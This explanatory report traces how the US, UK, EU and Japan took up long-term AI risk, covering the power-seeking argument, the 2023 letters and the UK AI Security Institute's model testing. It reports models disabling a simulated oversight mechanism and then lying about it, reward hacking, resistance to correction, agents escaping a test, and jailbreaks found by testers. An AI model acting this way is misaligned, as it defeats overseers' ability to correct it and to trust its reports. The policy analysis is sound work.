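# How the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan took up concerns about long-term risk from AI

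## The concern, the people who raised it and what counts as taking it up

Long-term risk from AI is the risk of catastrophe from AI systems more capable than those in use at the time of the warning. Its extreme form is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. For years, this concern came mostly from researchers, charities and writers on internet forums. From 2023, officials in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union also voiced it and made policy on it, and officials in Japan did so more sparingly.

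### How a capable system could escape control

The simplest complete version of the argument has three steps. Developers may build capable systems that pursue goals nobody intended. Such a system may resist correction, because it cannot reach its goal if people switch it off or retrain it. And it may become too capable for anyone to stop.

Unintended goals are a failure of alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. They can arise when developers reward the wrong thing. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) describes a program that learned to go round in circles collecting points in a racing game instead of finishing the race. They can also arise when developers reward the right thing in too narrow a setting. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science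 that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, describes an agent that learned to fetch a coin that was always in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

The claim about resistance rests on what philosophers call instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as staying in operation and holding resources, help with almost any goal. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, contrasts this with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to stop the people cleaning it up, whereas a capable system with a bad goal might resist efforts to correct it.

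The concern about systems too capable to stop involves two terms, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary and Bengio and colleagues set the bar higher, at "all or almost all cognitive tasks". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across most such tasks. The route usually proposed from AGI to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) traces the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2001, but the idea is older. The mathematician I. J. Good (1966) reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and could set off an "intelligence explosion".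 He wrote that people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Carlsmith puts less weight on a sudden explosion than some earlier writers did. He breaks the case into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it:

1. By 2070 developers can afford to build systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand what power would gain them.
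2. Developers have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that look attractive to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, with damage on the order of more than $1 trillion.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

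Because the premises are conditional, the overall probability is the product of their six probabilities. Carlsmith put it at about 5 percent in 2021 and raised it to more than 10 percent in May 2022. He calls the figure subjective and highly unstable, partly because a modest change in the probability of each premise can more than double the result. For example, six premises at 60 percent each (not his numbers) multiply to a little under 5 percent, while six at 70 percent multiply to almost 12 percent.

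The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the middle steps of the argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He grants that power is useful for many goals, but argues that an agent will not necessarily pursue it, because agents have several goals at once. Money would help him with many of his aims, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe depends on a stronger claim, that many AI agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad examines an informal defence of that claim and a set of mathematical theorems, and finds that neither establishes it.

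His objection shows a gap in the argument but does not disprove its conclusion. Part of his evidence is also weak. He asked the chatbot GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer fast, it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its trials, and it refused on sensible moral grounds. But a model's answers about its conduct are a poor guide to what it does during a task. Bengio and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which models, told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Those tests are artificial too, and nobody can use them to predict the behaviour of far more capable systems. Experts therefore disagree. Some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

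### Loss of control, misuse and present harms

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. Official definitions differ in how severe the situation must be. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios with "no clear path to regaining control". The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires only that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A model that engineers could not switch off for a day might meet the European definition but not the stricter one. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that much of this literature never defines control itself, so writers who agree that control might be lost can mean different things.

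In misuse, by contrast, the system does what its user wants, and the user wants to cause harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's computers. Bengio and colleagues classify misuse under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. The two overlap when somebody deliberately instructs a system to escape oversight. Misuse can also be catastrophic, so a government that worries that future AI could help someone cause a pandemic is worried about long-term risk in the sense used here, even if it accepts no claims about machines with goals of their own.

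Other harms, such as biased decisions about loans or policing, lost jobs and false information, need no advance in capability. Critics complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from these. Official reports can't cover every risk. The first International AI Safety Report, in 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on risks from the most capable general-purpose models, though it kept effects on jobs. The phrase "AI risks" in an official document could refer to any of these concerns, and readers can tell which only from the surrounding text.

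### The AI safety community

The AI safety community is the loose network of researchers, charities, funders and forum writers who work on catastrophic risk from advanced AI. It grew partly out of academic work on existential risk, such as Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and partly out of effective altruism, a movement that emerged around Oxford University in the 2010s. *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024) describes how effective altruism began as an attempt to apply rationalist philosophy to charitable giving and moved on to threats to humanity's long-term survival. The community also has roots in online forums, above all LessWrong, where people argued about these questions long before government ministers did.

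By the mid-2020s the concern had a substantial set of institutions behind it. Thorstad lists organisations that devote significant resources to existential risk from AI:

- nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety and the Centre for the Governance of AI
- grantmakers such as Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute
- research outfits such as Conjecture and Redwood Research
- university centres at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon
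- the companies OpenAI and Anthropic
- the AI safety institutes of the British and American governments, state bodies that test advanced models and study their risks

The last two entries show why the community has no clear boundary. OpenAI and Anthropic build the systems that the others warn about. The two institutes belong to governments, so counting them as members would make the claim that the community influenced governments partly true by definition. It makes more sense to treat state bodies as possible results of the community's influence than as members.

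Frazier compares belonging to the community to being a progressive or a conservative, in that people belong by sharing its concerns, without any formal membership. His definition includes people who fear the end of humanity, people who fear that AI will "at least" worsen existing social, political or environmental problems, and some who have never described themselves as members. This fairly reflects how loosely people use the label, but so broad a definition would also include many critics of the extinction argument.

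### Two public letters in 2023

The community's two best-known appeals came ten weeks apart. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the week before. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. They also asked for new regulators, independent audits, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

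When Kahn (2023) reported on the letter in *Fortune* on 29 March, more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed. The letter had 31,810 signatures by August 2026. It mixed long-term and present concerns, with propaganda and lost jobs in the same paragraph as "loss of control of our civilization", so it is not possible to tell from a signature alone which concern moved the signatory. Its notes cite Carlsmith's report alongside a well-known critique of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. No laboratory-wide pause followed, and a year later Frazier judged that the letter had done nothing to slow AI's momentum.

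The second appeal asked for much less, in a single sentence: that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety announced it on 30 May (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023), and Roose counted more than 350 signatories from the field (*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, 2023). They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the heads of three leading developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. A few politicians did, among them Ted Lieu, a US representative, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister (Center for AI Safety, *Statement on AI Risk*).

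The organisers wanted to make severe risks easier to discuss in public. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post on LessWrong that day, expressed the hope of bringing existential risk into mainstream debate. The sentence's brevity helped with that, but it gives no mechanism, date or remedy. Somebody who fears engineered pandemics but doubts that machines will seek power could sincerely sign it. An official who repeats it has endorsed a priority but very little of Carlsmith's argument.

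### Frazier's claim and a scale for testing it

On 22 May 2024, a year after the extinction statement, St. Thomas University law professor Kevin Frazier wrote that official actors in the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and "albeit to a lesser extent, Japan" had expressed concerns that originated with the AI safety community. The rest of this report tests that claim.

The claim that officials expressed a concern originating in the effective altruism community contains two assertions that need different evidence. The record can show whether officials voiced the concern, but its origin is harder to establish. Bengio and colleagues trace fears about loss of control to I. J. Good, Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, who wrote decades before effective altruism existed. The community therefore at most revived the idea, developed it and brought it to officials, and scholars who have studied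 its funding and influence disagree about how large a part it played in bringing it to them. It also takes little to count as having "expressed" the concern. Frazier opens his essay with a US Senate group's plan for AI policy and takes its section "Safeguarding Against AI Risks" as a sign of the community's influence, but that heading would equally suit a section on biased hiring software.

A finer measure has to separate talk from action. The following scale measures uptake, meaning how far an official body adopts the concern. It was devised for this report and has no official standing.

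1. **Dismissal.** Officials consider the concern and reject it as unfounded or too remote to matter.
2. **Mention.** Officials name the risk in a speech or document, and nothing depends on it.
3. **Stated reason.** Officials give the risk as a reason for a particular policy, which may be soft law, that is, guidance without legal penalties.
4. **Dedicated body.** The government funds an organisation with staff whose job includes studying or reducing the risk.
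5. **Binding duty.** The law obliges developers to do something about the risk, and the state can penalise those who do not.

Silence does not count as dismissal and has no place on the scale. A government can skip steps, move back down, or be on several steps at once when its legislature and executive disagree. Brookings notes that policymakers at the 2025 Paris summit shifted away from existential risk after two years of attention to AI safety at international meetings. Such a change of tone does not close an institute or repeal a law, so each position needs a date and a named body. A higher step is not necessarily a better policy, because a binding duty can be trivial and a well-funded institute can do more than a weak statute.

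Suppose a prime minister tells an audience that AI might end humanity, and no money, institution or bill follows. However dramatic the speech, it counts only as a mention, even though civil servants learn from such speeches what they can safely propose. If the prime minister had announced a testing programme in the same speech and given extinction as the reason, the concern would count as a stated reason that day, and the programme would count as a dedicated body once it had staff and a budget.

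A law that covers the risk without naming it is harder to classify. For example, a statute that makes companies report every serious computer incident would apply to a model that copied itself onto outside servers, even if the legislators had only data theft in mind. Developers would have a binding duty, but the legislators would not have adopted the concern, so the law counts as coverage and not as uptake. It reaches the fifth step only if an official text, such as a preamble, an explanatory note or a regulator's guidance, connects the duty with long-term risk.

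The EU's AI Act shows why the supporting texts matter. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", a phrase that is vague on its own. The Code of Practice is much more specific. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* quotes its definition of loss of control, which lists deception, resistance to goal modification and "power-seeking behaviour" among the possible sources. These terms are close to Carlsmith's. The definition is good evidence of how the Code's drafters understood the duties, but weaker evidence of what the legislators who voted for the Act had in mind.

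## What the four governments said before 2023

Officials in all four jurisdictions wrote about advanced AI years before the public letters of 2023, in documents that did not bind developers. By 2022, the United Kingdom had reached the third step on the scale of uptake, because its government gave long-term risk as a reason for work it planned to do. The United States and the European Union had only mentioned the risk. Japan barely reached the third step in 2017 and had fallen below it by 2022.

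### The United States

The White House considered superintelligence in the report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2016, in the last months of Barack Obama's presidency. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, drew on five public workshops and 161 written submissions. The report described the intelligence explosion that Good had imagined fifty years earlier, and a "dystopian" version in which people lose control of their future or die out. It concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

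The Council argued that in the near to medium term the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not fears about long-term risk were justified. It said that work on existing security, privacy and safety problems, along with research on longer-term capabilities, would build the capacity to handle worse problems later. If the Council was right, officials don't need to decide how likely a catastrophe is.

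But it is right only while AGI is far off. The Council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that AGI was at least decades away. Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and his chief technology officer, Megan Smith, wrote in a covering letter that machines were "very unlikely" to match people's general intelligence within 20 years. The evidence the Council cited was less settled. In one survey, half of the AI researchers gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040, and expert estimates in general ranged from 2030 to centuries away. A government might want a say in who trains the largest systems if it expects AGI in 2030, but it would have little reason to if it thinks AGI is a century away.

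The Council allowed for being wrong about the date. It recommended that a federal subcommittee watch for milestones and report to senior officials, and that companies tell the government when they expected to reach one. Researchers at the workshops suggested that AGI might be near if a single system could manage a wide range of loosely defined tasks, such as all the housework, if one method replaced several specialised ones, or if a system could apply skill from one task to another. The Council's example of the last was a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. By the end of 2022 language models could translate between many languages and write verse in them, which was a reason to reconsider the timetable.

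Some of the AI safety community's research also reached the White House as ordinary engineering, which officials could take seriously without believing anything about superintelligence. Several workshop speakers cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper. Its first author, Dario Amodei, later head of Anthropic, also spoke there. The Council reprinted the paper's five problems, all of them about a cleaning robot. One is reward hacking, in which a system meets its formal goal but defeats the goal's purpose. For example, a robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess might switch off its own vision.

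The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the community's older organisations, called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) and singled out the Council's support for research on longer-term capabilities. That support comes close to the third step of the scale, a stated reason for policy. However, the Council also wrote that harmful superintelligence should not be "the main driver" of AI policy, and its overall argument was that current policy hardly depended on the question. The second step, mention, fits better. This placement is firm for October 2016 but provisional for 2022, because the presidency had changed hands twice by then.

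### The European Union

Four months after the White House report, the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose a law on robots. The Parliament's resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), dealt mainly with who is liable when an autonomous machine injures someone. Members adopted it on 16 February by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary of the file, *Civil law rules on robotics*. The resolution's preamble begins with references to Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague. Further down, members accepted the possibility that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity".

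An earlier version of the European Parliament's text contained a much stronger sentence. It said that AI might surpass people "within the space of a few decades" and, if nobody prepared for it, challenge humanity's capacity to control its own creation and perhaps "to ensure the survival of the species". Parltrack, a website that tracks the Parliament's procedures, records an October 2016 amendment in the legal affairs committee that would have softened this a little. The amendment put the challenge "at some future point" and made it depend on a lack of close monitoring, but kept the reference to the survival of the species. The Parliament thus had a plain statement of existential risk in front of it six years before the extinction letter, but the text it adopted left out the timescale, the loss of control and the threat to survival. The wording doesn't show who wanted these removed, or why.

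The requests themselves still mentioned the concern, but did no more than that. Members called it essential that humans "have control over intelligent machines at all times", in a paragraph that also discusses the emotional attachment people may form to robots. They asked for research into "possible long-term risks and opportunities". They also asked the Commission to consider a European agency for robotics and AI, but justified it by the need for technical, ethical and regulatory expertise, with transport as an example. Even if the Commission had set up such an agency, that alone would not have shown that the EU was taking up concerns about long-term risk.

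The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set conditions for "high-risk" ones, such as hiring. The draft had no category for general-purpose models, which have no single use, but the final Act of 2024 added one.

### Japan

Japan proposed eight draft principles for AI developers when it hosted a meeting of G7 communications ministers in April 2016. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline* lists the principles, which include safety and accountability. A conference of experts advising the ministry then worked on the list, and in July 2017 the ministry announced nine principles in its *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society*.

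The Conference toward AI Network Society's *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions* (2017) lists "loss of control" among the risks to be reduced. Under its third principle, controllability, developers should assess the risks before release, for instance by testing a system in a laboratory or a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment). They should also consider whether people could effectively supervise the system and, if necessary, shut it down, disconnect it from networks or repair it. The guidelines also allow "other trustworthy AI systems" to do the supervising. On reward hacking, they cite the same paper by Amodei and his colleagues that the White House had used. On methods of checking systems in advance, they cite a 2015 research agenda from the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter.

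So people advising a Japanese ministry already knew of the community's work in 2017, but it is less clear that they had long-term risk in mind. They defined AI mainly with narrow systems already in practical use in mind, and noted in a footnote that the definition could extend to AGI. The controllability principle covers a delivery robot that ignores a stop button as well as a superintelligence that does. The guidelines also excluded development inside secure laboratories, partly to respect academic freedom, so they did not cover a model that became dangerous in training before anyone had connected it to a network. They were soft law, and the experts wrote that it was "NOT appropriate" to treat them as a route to regulation. Loss of control was nonetheless a stated reason for official guidance, which is enough for the third step.

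In the Conference toward AI Network Society's *Draft AI Utilization Principles* (2018), the same experts turned from developing AI to using it, on the grounds that systems can keep changing as they learn in use. That was a sensible extension, but it shifted attention away from the developer. The Japanese government's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* followed on 29 March 2019, according to the ministry's *Comparison of AI guidelines*. The government wanted an "AI-Ready Society", with Japan's skills, industries and institutions redesigned so that people could use AI effectively and safely. The 2017 guidelines, by contrast, had asked developers to keep AI under control. The ministry was still aware of the AI safety community, since the same comparison sets Japan's documents beside one from the Future of Life Institute.

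Japan's national AI strategies gave little space to long-term risk. *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that the 2019 strategy focused on research and skilled workers, and the 2022 strategy on getting AI into use. It found references to AI governance in the 2022 strategy "overwhelmingly low" compared with those in other countries' strategies from 2020 to 2022. This evidence is indirect because the comparison covers governance of every kind, including privacy rules, and not loss of control specifically. But a government that wrote little about governance in general probably did not treat loss of control as a priority. For 2022, Japan belongs no higher than the second step.

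### The United Kingdom

In September 2021 the British government published its *National AI Strategy*, a ten-year plan mostly about research, skills and economic growth. In it, the government wrote that it took seriously the "long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", using the AI safety community's term "non-aligned". The strategy then moves straight on to risks "here and now", such as deepfakes, misinformation from authoritarian regimes and attacks on critical infrastructure.

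Two of the strategy's actions follow from the concern. Under the first, the Office for AI, which was in charge of the strategy, would coordinate work across government "to accurately assess long term AI safety and risks". This included finding out how much technical expertise the government had and whether research infrastructure would be worth having. The second was to work with the security services, the armed forces and leading researchers on how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". The government also promised to follow progress in AI more closely and to consider both narrow and more general AI as "a top-level security issue".

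These measures resemble the White House's in 2016, which were also mainly research and monitoring. But the Council in Washington had told agencies that the concern should barely affect their policies, while the British government assigned civil servants to work on it, making it a stated reason for policy. The Office for AI was responsible for the whole strategy, so there was not yet a body dedicated to the concern. The list of actions included no budget or deadline for these two measures.

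The UK government placed no new duties on AI developers, and neither of its two actions on long-term risk required any company to change what it built. The government wanted "the most trusted and pro-innovation system" of AI governance in the world and had so far left AI to existing regulators, such as those for data protection, finance and medicines. It promised to review that arrangement in a white paper in early 2022. The options included adding new rules across all sectors and removing existing ones.

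### What policymakers said in interviews

Official texts are a poor guide to what the people behind them think. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) draws on interviews with 16 people, held from late 2019 through 2020. Some were civil servants for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked in companies and civil society groups. All had jobs that touched on the governance of AI or biotechnology, though not all worked on catastrophic risk. The interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes, with open questions about the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years and how well governments could deal with them. Nathan and Hyams coded the transcripts and grouped their findings into four themes: scepticism, realism, influence and governance outside government.

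The interviewees were sceptical that existing arrangements could cope with a catastrophe, but this did not mean they doubted that one could happen. When pressed, one person who had written AI policy was not sure what the response would be if AI rapidly developed powerful and malign capabilities. Several interviewees expected governments to act only after a disaster. In late 2019 a senior adviser compared pandemic preparedness with American homeland security before the attacks of September 2001, and feared that the world would see the need only when it was too late.

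The interviewees' explanations make up much of the "realism" theme. They said that states compete with one another and put their own citizens first, and that public bodies struggle to get steady funding for emergencies that haven't happened. But they were reluctant to attribute everything to power politics. One, a former government researcher, compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who have no time to think beyond the next thing. If that is right, governments neglected long-term risk partly because nobody had got round to it, and a small push at the right moment could achieve a good deal.

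An interviewee who worked to influence legislators described persuading a senior congressional staffer that certain catastrophic risks deserved more attention. Together they made a small change to the wording of a directive, and a significant sum went to research on the ethics of the issue. According to the interviewee, the member of Congress neither cared about the issue nor understood it. Others put more hope in non-governmental bodies, which could use codes of conduct, technical standards and better incentives for scientists to work on safety.

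Nathan and Hyams interviewed only sixteen people, recruited partly through their own contacts, so the interviews can't show how common such views were, and the two don't claim otherwise. Many of the most vivid remarks are about pandemics, and Japan's government was not among the institutions covered. The interviews do suggest why officials might have avoided the subject. One interviewee, who had brought the dangers of AGI to the attention of decision-makers, found that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and suggested the blander phrase "tail end risk mitigation". The former government researcher hoped that within three to five years it would be possible to tell a four-star general "I work on global catastrophic and existential risk" without looking like "a doomsday prepper". An official who shared the concern might well have kept it out of a government document, so a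 low place on the scale is weak evidence of what staff privately believed. This reluctance also makes the bluntness of the British strategy more surprising.

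## The United Kingdom: testing models first, legislation later

In 2021 the British government asked civil servants to assess long-term risk from AI. By the end of 2023 it employed scientists to test the most capable models, and in November 2026 the Prime Minister told Parliament that AI might advance beyond human control. Parliament passed no law specifically about the most capable models during this period.

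### The case for testing first

A law to control dangerous AI has to specify which models it covers, what developers must do and how a regulator will check compliance. In 2023 a handful of companies held most of the knowledge needed to write one. Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative Prime Minister, asked in a speech that October how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He wanted the state to learn to test the models itself, so that companies were not the only ones checking their own work.

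The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives two further reasons. The first is that only governments can run some of the tests, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. For example, judging whether a model's advice on building a weapon would work may require information that no state would give a software company. The second is that testing would produce evidence that governments could base international rules on. Such rules matter a good deal to the United Kingdom, since most of the leading developers are American and Parliament has limited power over what they do in California.

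The government therefore planned to build scientific capacity, bring other countries together to discuss the results, and then legislate. In its February 2024 response to a consultation on AI regulation, it wrote that every country would eventually need to legislate, once understanding of the risks had matured.

The weak point in this reasoning is that a state can also pass a law to gather information. Tax law, for example, lets inspectors ask for a company's accounts before they know what is in them. In 2023, Parliament could have required developers to submit their models for testing and left every other rule until later. Ministers instead asked companies for access, which was quicker than passing a statute. Companies may also be more open with scientists who can't fine them, but this approach made the programme depend on their consent.

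### From a white paper to an institute in eight months

The government published its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, on 29 March 2023, having promised it for early 2022. It left existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, without any new statute. It gave existential risk from AGI as an example of a "high impact but low probability" risk. Governments prepare for severe pandemics because an unlikely risk can still be important, but the white paper proposed only that officials at the centre of government monitor the risk from AGI.

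On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The official readout listed the risks they had discussed, from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". Six days later all three executives signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. It isn't clear from the readout who raised the subject or whether Sunak shared the worry, so it counts only as a mention on the scale of uptake. But in March the risk had been an item for officials to monitor, and now the Prime Minister was discussing it himself.

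In April the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. At that stage it talked about British competitiveness as much as safety. In June it appointed as chair Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had argued in the *Financial Times* two months earlier for slowing the race towards what he called "God-like AI". Under him the taskforce concentrated on risks from the most capable models, and in September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November, at the time of the Bletchley Park summit and its declaration, it became the AI Safety Institute. The United Kingdom had thus reached the fourth step on the scale, a dedicated body, within eight months of the white paper. Journalists later looked closely at the advisers and funders around this work.

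Ministers became more willing to spend money on existential risk from AI, but they still thought it improbable. In the autumn of 2023 the government published a discussion paper, *Future risks of frontier AI*, with five scenarios for 2030 that varied by capability and by factors such as geopolitics, ownership, safety measures and public attitudes. The paper found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future systems that were misaligned, misused or poorly controlled. It added that many experts considered this highly unlikely, because such systems would have to outpace efforts to contain them and gain control over critical systems. This assessment was close to the "low probability" given in March.

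### How "frontier AI" became an official term

Engineers had long called the best current work in their field its frontier. In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies made the word a policy category in their paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. They defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. By September the British taskforce had the term in its name, and in November frontier AI was the subject of the summit.

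For the summit, officials defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day. Anderljung and his colleagues had made danger part of their definition, but the government's definition only compares a model's capabilities with those of other models. A harmless model therefore counts as frontier AI if it leads the field, and a dangerous one stops counting once enough competitors overtake it. This works well for a laboratory choosing which models to test next, but it would work badly in a statute, because a developer's legal duties would depend on what its rivals released.

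The term "frontier AI" also helped ministers politically, because it let them discuss catastrophe without taking a view on AGI. The *Future risks* paper says that frontier models could be powerful or risky "without being an AGI". Officials interviewed a few years earlier had wanted a phrase that wouldn't scare their superiors, and "frontier AI" met that need.

Some of the researchers who used this vocabulary also joined the government. Jade Leung, one of Anderljung's co-authors, had led governance work at OpenAI. She later became chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, as it is now called, and the Prime Minister's AI adviser.

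### What the institute does when it evaluates a model

The AI Security Institute begins an evaluation by getting access to a model, usually before the developer releases it. Its staff then decide what to look for, giving priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, especially those that the most advanced AI capabilities make worse. The main areas are cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, criminal misuse and systems that act autonomously.

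For each area, the staff write tasks, have the model attempt them and score the results. They have built an open-source software framework for this, called Inspect. In a simple test, the model answers questions and an expert or a program marks the answers. In an agent test, staff give the model tools, such as a command line in a sealed-off network, and a goal, such as getting into a protected machine, then check whether it succeeded. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that institutes in several other countries and independent evaluators also use Inspect. This makes it easier for them to repeat one another's tests.

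The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains how staff measure what models can do. They compare models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols in chemistry and biology. Their autonomy tasks fall into three groups: precursors, which test skills a system would need before it could do something hazardous; simplified AI research, which tests whether models could greatly speed up AI development; and simplified self-replication, in which a model copies itself across computers. The last two groups bear directly on recursive self-improvement and loss of control. Because the tasks are simplified, a model that passes has shown some of the skills involved, but the score alone doesn't show that it could copy itself in the outside world against people trying to stop it.

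Staff measure the length of cyberattack task that a model can complete by itself. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026) reports that they first found this length doubling every eight months, but that by February 2026, with newer models, it was doubling in under five months. Over a year, tasks become almost three times as long if the length doubles every eight months, and more than five times as long if it doubles every five.

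Staff also attack the safeguards meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. A "universal jailbreak" is a general method of getting round them. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, a roughly 40-fold increase. This will deter casual misuse. But the testers could still find some way past every system's safeguards, so a determined group with a few days might too.

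The institute can tell a developer what it found, but it is not a regulator and can't stop a release. A good result also doesn't certify that a model is safe. Testing can show that a model is able to complete a dangerous task, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right instructions or tools. Cavanaugh and Camilleri still judge the institute highly effective. They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, and count ten other countries, including Japan, that have set up similar bodies.

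### Labour's promised bill and the change of name

The Labour Party's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that month, which set out its programme, the new government said only that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. No such bill followed. The campaign group ControlAI, which wants to prohibit superintelligence, points out that the government also promised to turn the institute from an advisory body into a statutory one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that in November 2026 the institute still had no legal power to make a company share a model.

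In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the science secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said that it would concentrate on security and crime and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept working on long-term risk, although its new name dropped "safety", the AI safety community's own word. In a letter to Parliament about the institute, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and wrote that the country could not ignore these risks. The government had retreated on legislation, but the institute's scientists continued to study loss of control, including by testing models for self-replication.

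### Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026. That summer, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The chair of a UK parliamentary committee then asked ministers whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, wanted to go much further. On 8 September he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking for his support. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that they included 15 former ministers, a former head of the civil service, the left-wing Labour MP John McDonnell and the Conservative peer Zac Goldsmith. ControlAI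 published the letter. The signatories also wanted Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to seek an international agreement.

The government answered that the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law, and bills introduced that way rarely pass without government support. The second reading of his bill, its first full debate, was scheduled for 13 November.

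At Labour's conference, AI minister Kanishka Narayan opposed a ban on superintelligence, arguing that Britain in effect already had one (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

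Lawyers told Breese that this overstated the law. A developer may train on material it owns or has licensed, so copyright makes training more expensive without forbidding it. If a company copies works without permission, the usual consequence is a civil claim by their owners. The claim about infrastructure is stronger as a description of 2026, but the government could later remedy a shortage of data centres for economic reasons, and a ban would still apply afterwards.

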